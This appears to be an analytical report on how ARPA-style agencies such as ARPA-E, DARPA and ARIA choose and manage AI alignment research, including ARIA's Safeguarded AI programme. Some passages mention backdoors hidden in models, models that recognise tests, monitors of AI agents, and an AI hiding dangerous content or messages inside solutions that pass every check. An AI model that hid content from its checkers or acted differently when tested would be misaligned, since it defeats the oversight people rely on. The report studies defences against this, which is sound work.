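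ARIA set alignment aside in this programme on the grounds that others were working on it, not because the team thought it unimportant. That reasoning may hold for the problems companies must solve to sell a useful product, but it is less convincing for alignment as a whole. A company has good reason to make an assistant follow instructions, but perhaps less reason to pay for research on supervising systems far more capable than any it sells, or to publish what it learns. The thesis contains no estimate of what industry spends on each problem. A ranking of alignment research could be useful to ARIA if it showed which problems companies were not working on, but existing rankings don't show this.

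### Three conditions for an ARPA-style programme

An important, neglected area can still be a poor subject for an ARPA-style programme. Azoulay and colleagues suggest three conditions for a suitable one. They had fields such as energy and defence in mind, so applying the conditions to alignment takes some judgment.

A field needs a mission with measurable goals, including intermediate ones. Without them, a manager cannot tell which projects to expand and which to stop. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the ARPA model would suit the BRAIN Initiative, a US programme to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand it. A good target can also outlast its programme. For example, ARPA-E's cost target for electricity storage became the industry's usual benchmark.

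The technology should also be immature. Azoulay and colleagues use the idea of an S-curve, on which performance improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as researchers put in more effort. They think the ARPA model works best near the start of the curve, when few people have explored an idea. This may explain some low scores in the IAPS survey. Near the start, a little extra effort brings little visible progress, so experts should doubt that $10 million would achieve much in two years. A larger programme might still reach the steep part of the curve.

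Finally, the usual path from research to use should be working badly. New energy technologies often need expensive demonstrations and must compete with established suppliers as soon as they reach the market. In the drug industry, by contrast, start-ups take drugs through early trials and larger companies then buy the start-ups, so an ARPA-style agency has less to fix.

The table applies these conditions to five areas of alignment research. The verdicts are rough, and someone with inside knowledge of AI companies' plans might change several of them.

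| Research area | Measurable goals | Immature technology | Poor path to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Yes | Mostly not | No |
| Oversight of AI agents | Yes | Yes | Mainly between organisations |
| Interpretability | For narrow tasks | Yes | Partly |
| Formal verification | Where someone can write the specification | For AI systems, yes | Yes |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | In artificial tests | Perhaps too immature | Unclear |

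Dangerous-capability evaluations, which rank near the top of the IAPS survey, fit worst. Progress is easy to measure, but AI companies and government institutes already run such tests and can adopt better ones quickly. Much of the remaining work is writing more and harder questions, which an ordinary grant or contract could fund. The exception is testing models that can recognise a test, a problem the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes. A programme could aim for evaluations that predict how such models behave in real use. That goal is measurable, the methods are at an early stage, and a company might be reluctant to find out that its own tests had misled it.

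Formal verification ranked 54th in the survey, but its progress can be measured. A machine-checked proof either holds or does not, and a manager can track how large a system people can verify and at what cost. Verifying ordinary software is established in a few industries, but verifying systems that contain AI is at a much earlier stage. The path to use is poor because proofs need rare specialists and few customers demand them. DARPA has had some success with ordinary software. Its HACMS programme, which Fisher developed when she worked there, used formal methods to protect military vehicles from hackers. In a 2017 demonstration described by The Sociable, the software stopped a cyberattack on an unmanned helicopter in flight.

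That precedent has limits. Engineers can specify that outsiders must not take control of a helicopter, but nobody knows how to write a specification for "does not harm people" that a proof checker could use. The case for an ARPA-style programme is therefore strongest for AI that controls something well understood, such as a power grid, and weakest for a general-purpose assistant. A problem can also meet the conditions even if the research would not work, so the survey's sceptics could accept that formal verification suits the ARPA model and still expect the programme to fail.

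Whether interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, qualifies depends on the goal. "Understand how the model works" has the same weakness as the BRAIN Initiative. A manager could instead plant a hidden behaviour in a model and measure how often teams find it, how long they take and how many false alarms they raise. This would make the programme manageable, but teams might become good at finding planted behaviours without learning much about those that arise in ordinary training. The path to use is clearer for companies, which can apply interpretability to their own models, than for outside researchers, who often cannot inspect the most capable models.

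Oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) is easier to measure. Researchers can calculate the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches at a given rate of false alarms. The field is young, but companies that sell agents have strong reasons to monitor them, so an extra programme might add little. A programme could add more when agents from different organisations deal with each other, because no single company sees the whole exchange or is responsible for it.

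Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to reveal what it knows but does not report. Researchers can test a method artificially by training a model to hide a fact and seeing whether the method recovers it. They can score the result because they know the fact. There is no obvious way to score a method in the most important case, where the model knows something that people cannot check. Research this early may be closer to basic science, and Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model is unsuitable for that. A DARPA seedling, or one of the small "opportunity seed" grants that ARIA's directors can award outside their programmes, would be a cheaper way to find out whether a larger programme makes sense.

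In most of these areas, one part suits an ARPA-style programme much better than the rest. A ranking of whole areas is therefore of limited use to a programme manager, who needs a narrower problem with a numerical target. But a high-ranked area such as evaluations can contain a good programme even when most of the area is crowded.

### What the agencies have funded

DARPA and IARPA began funding research on the reliability and security of AI several years before the IAPS survey. IARPA's TrojAI and DARPA's GARD both began in 2019. TrojAI's researchers look for backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker hides in a model and can trigger later. GARD's researchers worked on defences against inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model. DARPA's more recent AIQ programme seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do, and its SABER programme is building a team to find weaknesses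 in the military's AI systems by attacking them.

These choices have no clear relationship with the survey's ranking. TrojAI is close to the detection of tampered models and poisoned data, which respondents thought important but only moderately tractable for $10 million. AIQ partly overlaps with predicting models' abilities, which ranked first, and with formal verification, which ranked far lower. The agencies' missions explain the selection better. Armies and intelligence services have enemies who will try to corrupt or fool their systems, which may be why three of the four programmes deal with attacks. TrojAI and GARD began before the survey existed, so any overlap with it is coincidence in the sense used here.

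ARIA had more opportunity to use one, because its first Scaling Trust thesis appeared six months after the IAPS survey and the first Singapore Consensus. The nearly £50 million programme has three parts, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* and the thesis. The first is the Arena, a series of contests in which AI agents must complete tasks while following security rules that other teams try to make them break. The second pays for open-source tools, and the third for fundamental research. Early grants include work on embedding watermarks in robots' movements and on "self-proving" models, which learn to produce checkable proofs with their answers.

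Parts of the programme closely match the IAPS survey. O'Brien and colleagues recommended multi-agent testbeds to funders with modest budgets, and the Arena is a large one. The theory work includes provable guarantees for AI security, which are closer to areas ranked in the survey's lower half. The ranking alone would not justify putting both in one programme. The thesis combines them because contests show whether tools survive an attack, and theory can rule out designs that could never work.

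The thesis cites technical papers, essays, company announcements and earlier DARPA programmes, including two on cryptography. Its sources do not include the IAPS survey, the Singapore Consensus or any other ranking of research priorities. One of the suggested readings, by Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford, sets out open problems in the security of interacting agents, but it is one researcher's agenda rather than a consensus. ARIA says the call for proposals derives from the thesis, and the thesis from the opportunity space.

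The team may have read the rankings without citing them, and expert opinion also reaches programmes through people. The thesis acknowledges the participants in the October workshop and David Dalrymple, who contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus. But ARIA says it chose the problem because coordination is neglected and because ARIA can bring different fields together and run a neutral contest. Scaling Trust matches parts of the ranking, but on the published evidence, the team would probably have chosen the same problem even if the survey had ranked multi-agent research last.

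## How projects are selected and stopped: reviewers' averages against one manager's judgment

After an ARPA-style funder chooses a problem and invites proposals, it has to decide which teams to fund. ARPA-E's programme directors see reviewers' scores but don't have to follow them, so their choices, which the agency records, can be compared with those that average scores would have produced.

### What an average score rewards

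Averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes, much as it kept contested areas away from the top of the IAPS ranking. Suppose three reviewers score a proposal from 1 to 5, and the first two give it a 4. A 5 from the third raises the average from 4 to only 4.33, while a 1 lowers it to 3, because a good score leaves more room below it than above. A proposal that all three reviewers score 4 also beats one that gets 5, 5 and 1, which averages 3.67.

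This would happen even if reviewers judged every proposal fairly. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested whether reviewers also mark down new ideas. The team and an American medical school ran a competition for research on endocrine-related disease, which drew 150 proposals. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and a proposal counted as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature.

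Other things equal, the estimated score for the most novel proposal was 2.7 points lower than for the least novel, and most of the drop occurred among the most novel fifth of proposals. Among more conventional proposals, slightly more novelty raised scores. The result is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests, because nobody can assign novelty at random and the estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Boudreau and colleagues also can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. But if the penalty is a bias, adding reviewers won't remove it, because averaging cancels only the errors that reviewers don't share.

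A programme manager would not necessarily do better. In the same experiment, researchers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point between the furthest proposals and the closest. They penalised novelty about as much whether or not they knew the subject well. Managers are usually experts in their programme's field, so they may be especially hard on the proposals they understand best.

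The timing of a review can also affect which questions scientists choose to study. Gross and Bergstrom modelled this in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it* (2021), which *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites. Ex ante review judges a proposal before the work starts, and ex post review judges the finished work. Suppose a scientist thinks an experiment has a 50% chance of producing a certain result, but most of the field would put the chance at 5%. Reviewers of the proposal would apply their own 5% and see a probable waste of money. If the scientist did the experiment anyway and got the result, reviewers of the finished paper would find it more interesting because the result surprised them. A scientist who needs a grant first therefore has reason to choose a question on which reviewers already share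 their expectations.

Some review systems discourage risk further. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) examines an NSF trial in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals. According to the paper, bonuses for good reviewing can deter reviewers from backing a risky proposal if they expect the group to disagree.

ARPA-style funders also decide before the work starts, so they still face the problem Gross and Bergstrom describe. But an applicant has to convince only one person, who can ask questions and look at early results before paying for the rest.

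### How often ARPA-E's directors depart from the scores

At ARPA-E, outside reviewers score each full proposal on potential impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Applicants can reply to the reviews. The programme director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the agency's director nearly always agrees.

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, analysed 1,216 full proposals to 33 ARPA-E programmes between 2009 and 2015. The proposals had three reviews each on average, and ARPA-E selected 31% of them. To estimate what ordinary peer review would have selected, they took the same number of proposals in each programme as the director had chosen, but picked those with the highest average scores. For example, ARPA-E selected 9 of the 74 proposals to a programme on batteries for electric vehicles,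 so any of the nine that scored below the ninth-highest average would have been rejected.

They repeated the exercise with each proposal's lowest score and its highest. The table shows the results for 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, on which ARPA-E spent $393 million.

| Score used for ranking | What the rule favours | Funded projects below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Proposals without a detractor | 52% |
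| Average | Proposals that reviewers like overall | 55% |
| Highest | Proposals with a champion | 47% |

Only 27% of the projects cleared all three cut-offs, and 28% cleared none.

Directors did pay some attention to reviewers. Choosing at random would have put about 69% of projects below the cut-off. Each extra point of average score was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of selection, compared with 47 percentage points if ARPA-E had simply ranked proposals by average. When Goldstein and Kearney put both the lowest and the highest score into their model, the highest helped to predict selection, but the lowest made no significant difference. Directors apparently wanted at least one enthusiastic reviewer and cared much less whether another objected. They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score, although only 2% of reviews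 used the word.

Some directors said in interviews that they ignored the scores and read the comments. They also wanted a variety of approaches. The battery programme, for example, funded new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. A reviewer who sees only a few proposals can't judge how well one complements the rest of the proposals.

Some directors used their freedom much more than others. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) applied a similar cut-off and found that the share of selected projects that scored below it ranged from about 30% in one programme to 91% in another.

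### When ten long shots beat ten safe projects

A director's interest in variety makes sense because the value of a risky project depends on what else is in the programme. As an invented example, suppose a safe project always returns 1, and a risky one returns 8 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The risky project returns 0.8 on average, so a reviewer comparing the two would be right to prefer the safe one. A funder that adds up its returns should also prefer ten safe projects, which return 10, to ten risky ones, which return 8 on average.

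The answer changes if only the best result counts. Ten safe projects then return 1. If the risky projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and the best result is worth on average

8 × (1 − 0.9^10) ≈ 5.2

If the ten risky projects all succeed or fail together, they return 0.8, the same as a single project. Real programmes usually fall in between. Suppose all ten projects depend on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being true, and each has an even chance of success if it is. Each project still succeeds 10% of the time, but the best result is worth only about 1.6 on average, and adding more teams would hardly raise it.

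| Ten projects | Average total | Average best result |
|---|---|---|
| All safe | 10 | 1 |
| All risky, independent | 8 | 5.2 |
| All risky, sharing one assumption | 8 | 1.6 |
| All risky, succeeding or failing together | 8 | 0.8 |
| Nine risky and independent, one safe | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Nine risky, succeeding or failing together, one safe | 8.2 | 1.7 |

Replacing one risky project with a safe one slightly improves the portfolio of independent projects and more than doubles the value of the portfolio whose projects succeed or fail together.

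In alignment research, counting only the best result makes sense when a solution is easy to copy. If one team in ten found a reliable way to extract what a model has learned, every AI company could in principle use it, and the nine failures would have cost only money. Counting only the best result makes less sense for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a good test of a model's knowledge of pathogens doesn't replace a test of its hacking ability. Each good test adds value, so a funder should care more about the average return across projects.

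Independence is harder to achieve. Ten teams trying to verify general-purpose AI systems could all fail because nobody can write a usable specification, and ten teams studying today's language models could all fail to produce anything lasting if companies switch to a very different design. A manager can reduce this risk by choosing teams that rely on different assumptions, but the existing rankings score each area separately and don't show which areas would fail together. A funder that followed the IAPS ranking in order, which has several kinds of evaluation near the top, might fund several projects that share much the same risk.

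Sometimes the worst outcome matters more than the best. Most failed research produces nothing, but a safety method that only seems to work could lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a funder backs ten useless methods, and each has a 5% chance of passing the final test by luck. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If all ten passed or failed together, it would be 5%, so independence increases the risk in this case. A funder can still take risks when it chooses projects, but it needs a much stricter standard for declaring a method ready to use, and probably a second test designed by people who didn't develop the method.

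### Changing and stopping projects

Active management is meant to make risky projects affordable. To continue the invented example, suppose each project costs £3 million over three years. If a manager can spot half of the eventual failures after a year and stop them at a cost of £1 million each, the average project costs £2.1 million. The same £30 million then pays for 14 projects instead of ten, and the average best result rises from 5.2 to about 6.2. This depends on stopping the right projects. If the manager also stopped half of the eventual successes, the money would pay for 15 projects, but each would have only a 5% chance of success. The average best result would be about 4.3, lower than if the funder had let the original ten run to completion.

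ARPA-E's directors make these decisions every quarter. They rate a project green if it is meeting its milestones, yellow if it has missed some but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover. Across the quarters the National Academies examined, 55% of ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. Nearly all the projects ARPA-E ended early were red at the time, but no rule forces a director to stop a red project. A red project had about a one in three chance of a better rating the next quarter, and some that were red for several quarters in a row still ran their full term.

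The agency stops far fewer projects than the example assumes. The assessment reports that 25 of 440 completed projects ended early, which is just under 6%. Elsewhere it gives a total of only 234 completed projects, which would make the share closer to 11%. Either way, ending projects early can't have saved much of ARPA-E's budget. Changes to continuing projects were much more common. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the average project gained $0.2 million and half a year. The director may relax or drop a target that a team misses, or set harder targets for a team that meets its own easily.

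Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that ARPA-E's staff responded more to poor performance than to strong performance, and changed timelines especially often. Projects they shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up a similar size. This suggests directors could recognise weak projects, although losing funding partway through may also have disrupted the work.

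The person who stops a project is often not the one who chose it. About 70% of the projects in the National Academies' data changed programme director at least once, and the committee found no sign that this harmed them. A new director may find it easier to end a project, since that doesn't mean admitting a mistake.

Active management limits only a funder's financial losses. ARIA could cancel part of its Safeguarded AI programme, but no funder can withdraw a flawed safety method that companies have already adopted. A consensus ranking is also little help in deciding which projects to stop, because it reflects opinion about the field and doesn't show whether a team is meeting its milestones.

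### Does discretion produce better research?

The most direct evidence again comes from ARPA-E. Of the 165 finished projects, 45% had produced a publication, 42% a patent application and 32% some commercial progress, such as private investment or a new company. Goldstein and Kearney compared projects from below the cut-offs with the rest, adjusting for programme, type of organisation and initial budget. Projects with low average scores did about as well as the others on every measure. Projects that at least one reviewer had scored badly were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the three outputs. These were the only clear differences in 15 comparisons, and with that many, one or two could easily be chance.

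This comparison is imprecise, however. By a rough calculation from the standard errors, projects with low average scores could have been from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to lead to a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't observe what happened to the highly rated proposals that directors had turned down. Since directors had approved every project in the comparison, the result suggests that reviewers' scores did little to predict outcomes among approved projects, but it doesn't show that directors picked better projects than the reviewers would have.

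The National Academies committee came to a similar view in 2017. It found no evidence that discretion had led to poorer outcomes, but considered the number of completed projects too small for regression analysis. Goldstein and Kearney supplied the analysis as the committee's consultants, so its view isn't independent confirmation. Kearney has also disclosed that he invests for a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

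None of this work could detect the rare successes that ARPA-E exists to produce. If one project in a thousand transforms an industry, a sample of 165 has about a 15% chance of containing one. If discretion doubled the rate, that chance would rise only to about 28%. The committee thought that discretion might lead to more big winners and more complete failures, with the same average, but that this would take years to see. The law that created ARPA-E gives no guidance on what "transformational" means, so people could disagree about whether the agency had found a winner.

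Comparisons with other funders and companies are more favorable to ARPA-E, but they test the whole agency rather than its method of choosing projects. Azoulay and colleagues report that its awards led to patents more often than similar awards from elsewhere in the Department of Energy. Physics Today covered a later study, co-written by Goldstein, which found that start-ups with ARPA-E awards went on to patent at twice the rate of other clean-technology start-ups. Goldstein told Federal News Network that patents were a proxy, because lower costs and new products take longer to appear. ARPA-E may also have picked companies that would have patented a lot anyway. ARPA-E itself objected that the study left out start-ups that came from university research the agency had sponsored.

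Famous successes are weaker evidence. DARPA marked its 50th anniversary with a report on its part in the internet, GPS and stealth technology, but outsiders have rarely been able to count the failures. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers who had ever had access to DARPA's internal archives. Without a full record, it is hard to tell good judgment from luck. If 100 managers each randomly picked ten of the independent long shots in the example, about 65 managers would have at least one success. ARPA-E's nearly 1,200 projects had led to 92 new companies by May 2021, according to Canary Media's *ARPA-E’s new focus*, but nobody knows how many of those companies would have started without the agency.

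A study of machine-learning papers casts some doubt on ARPA-E directors' preference for proposals with a champion. A few funders have turned that preference into a rule, the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer save a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used a version since 2017. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the reasoning behind the rule on 10,625 papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations had rejected. Wang used different rules to pick papers from this group, each time picking 10% as many as the conference had accepted, and compared their later citations. The papers with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations, on average, than those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, which did no better than papers picked by lottery.

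Machine learning is close to alignment research, so the finding is a reason not to treat a single high score as a sign of hidden promise. But Wang could use only the scores, while a programme director also questions the applicants and reads the comments. Wang couldn't verify a citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. Because the study compared average citations, it can't show which rule would have found the rare paper that changed the field.

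Reviewers' scores also have a mixed record. Wang cites an Australian study in which 59% of funded grants would sometimes have been rejected if different reviewers had scored them. In another study, of 6,873 American grants for heart, lung and blood research, scores were barely better than chance at predicting which projects would produce a highly cited paper. A programme director may therefore lose little by departing from such scores.

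A single judge is also unreliable, and there are no other scores to average out the errors. The National Academies committee mentions research on companies whose managers could overrule a hiring test. The people these managers hired despite low scores tended to leave sooner than higher scorers. ARPA-E can't easily check whether its directors make similar mistakes, because each runs only a programme or two. The agency also finds directors mainly by word of mouth, and 29 of the 32 the committee studied were men, so it may keep hiring people with the same blind spots.

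One manager's mistakes can affect every project in a programme. A manager with a mistaken view of how advanced AI will work may choose ten teams whose projects all depend on it, and those projects will probably fail together even if their methods look different. DARPA is partly protected because its many managers are unlikely to all share the same view. An agency with only one or two alignment programmes has much less protection, so it has more reason to ask outside experts which assumptions its projects share.

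## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme from launch to redirection

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was based on one person's view of how advanced AI would develop, and ARIA changed much of the programme when that view turned out to be partly wrong. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, designed the programme (The Next Web, 2024) as one of the agency's first programme directors. ARIA backed it with £59 million in 2024 and still reports that figure.

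### The plan of 2024

Companies usually look for dangerous behaviour in an AI model in two ways before they release it. They run evaluations, which put a fixed set of questions to the model and count the unsafe answers. They also do red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, argued that both methods can reveal a problem but give little confidence that there are no others. He wanted a guarantee of this form:

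for every starting condition C in the family I, P(unsafe behaviour from C) ≤ p

Here, I is the set of all situations in which the system might plausibly start, and p is the risk that people have agreed to accept. The set can be infinite, so nobody could test every case, and someone would have to prove the statement instead.

Dalrymple proposed to obtain such proofs through a "gatekeeper", a set of AI and human checks between a powerful AI system and the world. For an electricity grid, it would work roughly as follows:

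1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen, or must happen only very rarely.
2. Developers train an AI controller in a way that makes it easier to prove things about.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, assuming the model of the grid is right.
4. A simple program, which people have verified, checks the proof.
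5. The operator connects the controller to the grid only if the proof is valid.

People have to trust the model of the grid, the specification and the checker, but not the AI that searches for the proof, because a false proof would fail the check.

The programme had three technical areas. Dalrymple designed each one to disprove a common objection.

| Technical area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
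|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | Tools that let experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | An AI system that provably met a specification could not compete economically | A controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation and has a proven safety bound |
| Applications | Nobody would use such systems, because ordinary AI would win the market | An organisation that uses one in its daily operations |

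He wanted the programme to end with a working example in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Candidates included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

The programme's larger, political aim was to make rival AI powers willing to use the most capable AI only inside systems with proven safety bounds, instead of racing ahead. Dalrymple modelled this choice. He estimated that people expected the safe route to need 30 years of research and to deliver about 3% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime, which gave nobody a reason to agree to it. He hoped that a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. His model had an equilibrium at under 15 years and over 5%, in which every player would cooperate as long as the others did. He acknowledged that these thresholds depended on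 his modelling assumptions. Whatever the exact thresholds, the plan needed rival governments and companies to change their minds, so it could fail even if the technology worked.

### What a guarantee would guarantee

Dalrymple developed the theory with 16 co-authors, several of them well known. It grew partly out of the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, where he, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark realised how similar their ideas were. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three things: a world model describing how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defining which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishing that the system meets the specification according to the model.

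Each part can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be an opaque simulator trained on data, a causal model that experts have checked line by line, or something derived from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues put verifiers on a scale from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read. They thought strong guarantees needed at least level 8, where a method can measure how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. ARIA soon accepted less, when Dalrymple widened the machine-learning work to include level 7 in a later edition of the programme thesis. Methods at that level would check every case only if they ran for ever.

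A proof about a model applies to the real world only as far as the model is right. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps. Then the probability that the real system meets its specification is at least

(1 − ε)^n

If errors are independent, an error rate of one in a thousand per step gives only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. The chance rises to 99.9% if the error rate is one in a million. A system that makes many decisions therefore needs either an extremely reliable world model or a short-term guarantee that someone renews.

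The specification matters just as much. As an example, Dalrymple gave a limit on the harm that an AI controller causes:

P(someone is harmed under the AI controller and would not have been harmed if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

The second half of the condition keeps outages that a storm would have caused anyway from counting against the controller. But it also makes the result depend on what "doing nothing" means. If the comparison is with a grid that nobody controls, an AI system could meet the specification and still be more dangerous than the human operators it replaced.

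### Critics and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a software-testing library used by about a million developers, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters overstate what it can do. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he pointed out that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Tools that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact can also reach conclusions that don't apply to the real program.

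The gatekeeper design partly avoids this problem because nobody would have to verify the largest model, which could search for proofs or help train a smaller controller. The controller would still need a proof, though, and it would usually contain a neural network.

Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is harder to answer. He said that guaranteed safe AI hadn't solved the safety problem but had "moved it around a bit", because somebody must now show that the world model matches the world. Nora Ammann, who co-authored the 2024 paper and later took over ARIA's programme, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* to answer several critics. She argued that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature itself. Engineers can also monitor the system while it runs and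 switch to a simpler backup controller when events depart from the model.

This is a good answer for systems that engineers already understand. But if a model allows for almost anything, it will nearly always be right, and almost no useful controller will pass the test. The method needs a model that is broad enough to be true but narrow enough for a useful controller to pass, and an electricity grid may well have one. Ammann accepted that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do.

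Dalrymple and colleagues gave a more ambitious reply. They argued that if an AI system can carry out elaborate plans that endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, since the AI might predict the world well without giving people a model they can read and check. They acknowledge in the paper that accuracy and readability may conflict when a model has to include human behaviour.

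The two sides were far apart on biology, for example. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had proposed that machines for making DNA should have to prove that their products are safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds thought this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggested checking only whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. That check would be much simpler than simulating a body, but it would block some useful gene therapies, and she conceded that it was still too hard for current technology.

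Critics also asked whether anyone can write down what "safe" means. Dalrymple and colleagues admitted that a specification for never giving harmful advice would need a very detailed world model and a definition of harm, which people dispute. A simpler substitute might work until an AI system optimises for it and finds its gaps. Ammann proposed a much narrower specification that lists the states a particular system must avoid. She also noted that other approaches to AI safety have the same difficulty and often leave their specifications implicit. Outsiders can at least find the mistakes in an explicit specification.

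Someone must still decide which risks are acceptable. The proof checker can't do this, because it would accept a specification that served only the company that wrote it. Dalrymple wanted groups of affected people to deliberate on the question, and ARIA has funded social scientists to study how they could do so.

A cleverer AI might also hide something dangerous inside a solution that passes every check. As a defence, Ammann proposed requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only provide that solution or decline, so it would have almost no room to hide a message. Few practical problems have exactly one acceptable answer, but she suggested a weaker limit on the AI's choice might be enough.

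### The cancelled £18 million award

ARIA planned to give £18 million, about 30% of the budget, to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. Dalrymple wanted a single organisation partly because he expected the results to be easy to misuse. A method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for malicious ones. The chosen organisation would need strong security and a board to decide what to publish. In a first phase, ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

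ARIA cancelled the second phase shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple described the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. He told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select none of the teams. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, and quickly agreed. They called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who approved the cancellation on the call.

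Dalrymple's reason was the speed of AI progress. Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce.

This decision applied the rule of additional effect to a programme that had already begun. Dalrymple now expected more to happen without ARIA's money, which lowered the value of spending it. He had not concluded that the abilities were less valuable or that the teams would fail. ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's tools, which companies had less reason to build for themselves.

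ARIA's account doesn't address the risk that companies might supply the abilities without the safeguards Dalrymple had wanted around them. His thesis called for a board whose only mission was to ensure that the benefits to humanity exceeded the risks, and nothing suggests that one will appear by default. The account also doesn't mention consulting anyone outside the agency. ARIA hasn't publicly explained what the teams had proposed, so outsiders can't judge whether it lost a good project.

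The quick decision saved money and probably months of selection work, but it may have reduced goodwill toward ARIA among researchers who had spent months on their proposals. Azoulay and colleagues' warning about losing a community's trust applies here, although ARIA had paid the teams for the first phase.

### From power grids to secure software

Next, in the first half of 2026, ARIA dropped a planned second call for applications projects on physical systems such as grids and supply chains, and moved the funding's main focus to cybersecurity. Existing projects would run to their scheduled end, and a few might be extended. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan assumed that companies might keep high-risk AI off the open market, in which case a gatekeeper would have offered a safer way to release it. ARIA concluded that events had disproved this assumption.

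Dalrymple also stepped down as programme director to become a technical adviser, and Ammann replaced him. She had worked on the programme since before its launch and had taken part in the conversation that ended the machine-learning award, so she couldn't judge the work as an outsider, as some new directors can.

In her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gave a second reason for the new direction: timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. This removed the political half of Dalrymple's plan. She chose to concentrate on making society more resilient instead, which makes sense if agreement is unlikely, because secure software protects its users whether or not rival AI developers cooperate.

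The programme now has two technical areas, tooling and applications. Under tooling, researchers are building open-source software that lets many AI agents write programs and prove them correct in parallel. Part of it would resemble a shared database that accepts a new claim only with a valid proof. As AI takes over the proofs, more of the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions, so another group is developing ways for a small team of people to review those.

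#### The HACMS precedent

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the tests in the DARPA programme that serves as the main precedent. Professional hackers first had six weeks with the programme's vehicles and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over a small quadcopter in flight by making it ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer.

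Researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that attackers could not exploit a large class of memory errors, that the aircraft would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that any valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controls. After 16 months they gave the hackers another six weeks with the new version, which had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and the hackers could not break in.

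The result is impressive because the attackers knew everything about the design, but it had clear limits. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly and excluded physical attacks, and their proofs did not prevent an enemy from jamming the radio. The first secure version also lacked some of the original's navigation functions. Fisher and colleagues had helped to run the programme they were reporting on.

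The other obstacle is that proofs have required far more work as systems grow, and Ammann hopes AI can remove it. As a first test, Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall to protect power and water systems that now communicate over the internet.

Fisher was about to take over at ARIA when the agency announced the change, but the idea behind it was older. The 2024 paper had listed replacing insecure software with verified versions as one use of guaranteed safe AI, and Ammann had cited HACMS in her reply to critics. Fisher's experience may still have helped get the new plan approved.

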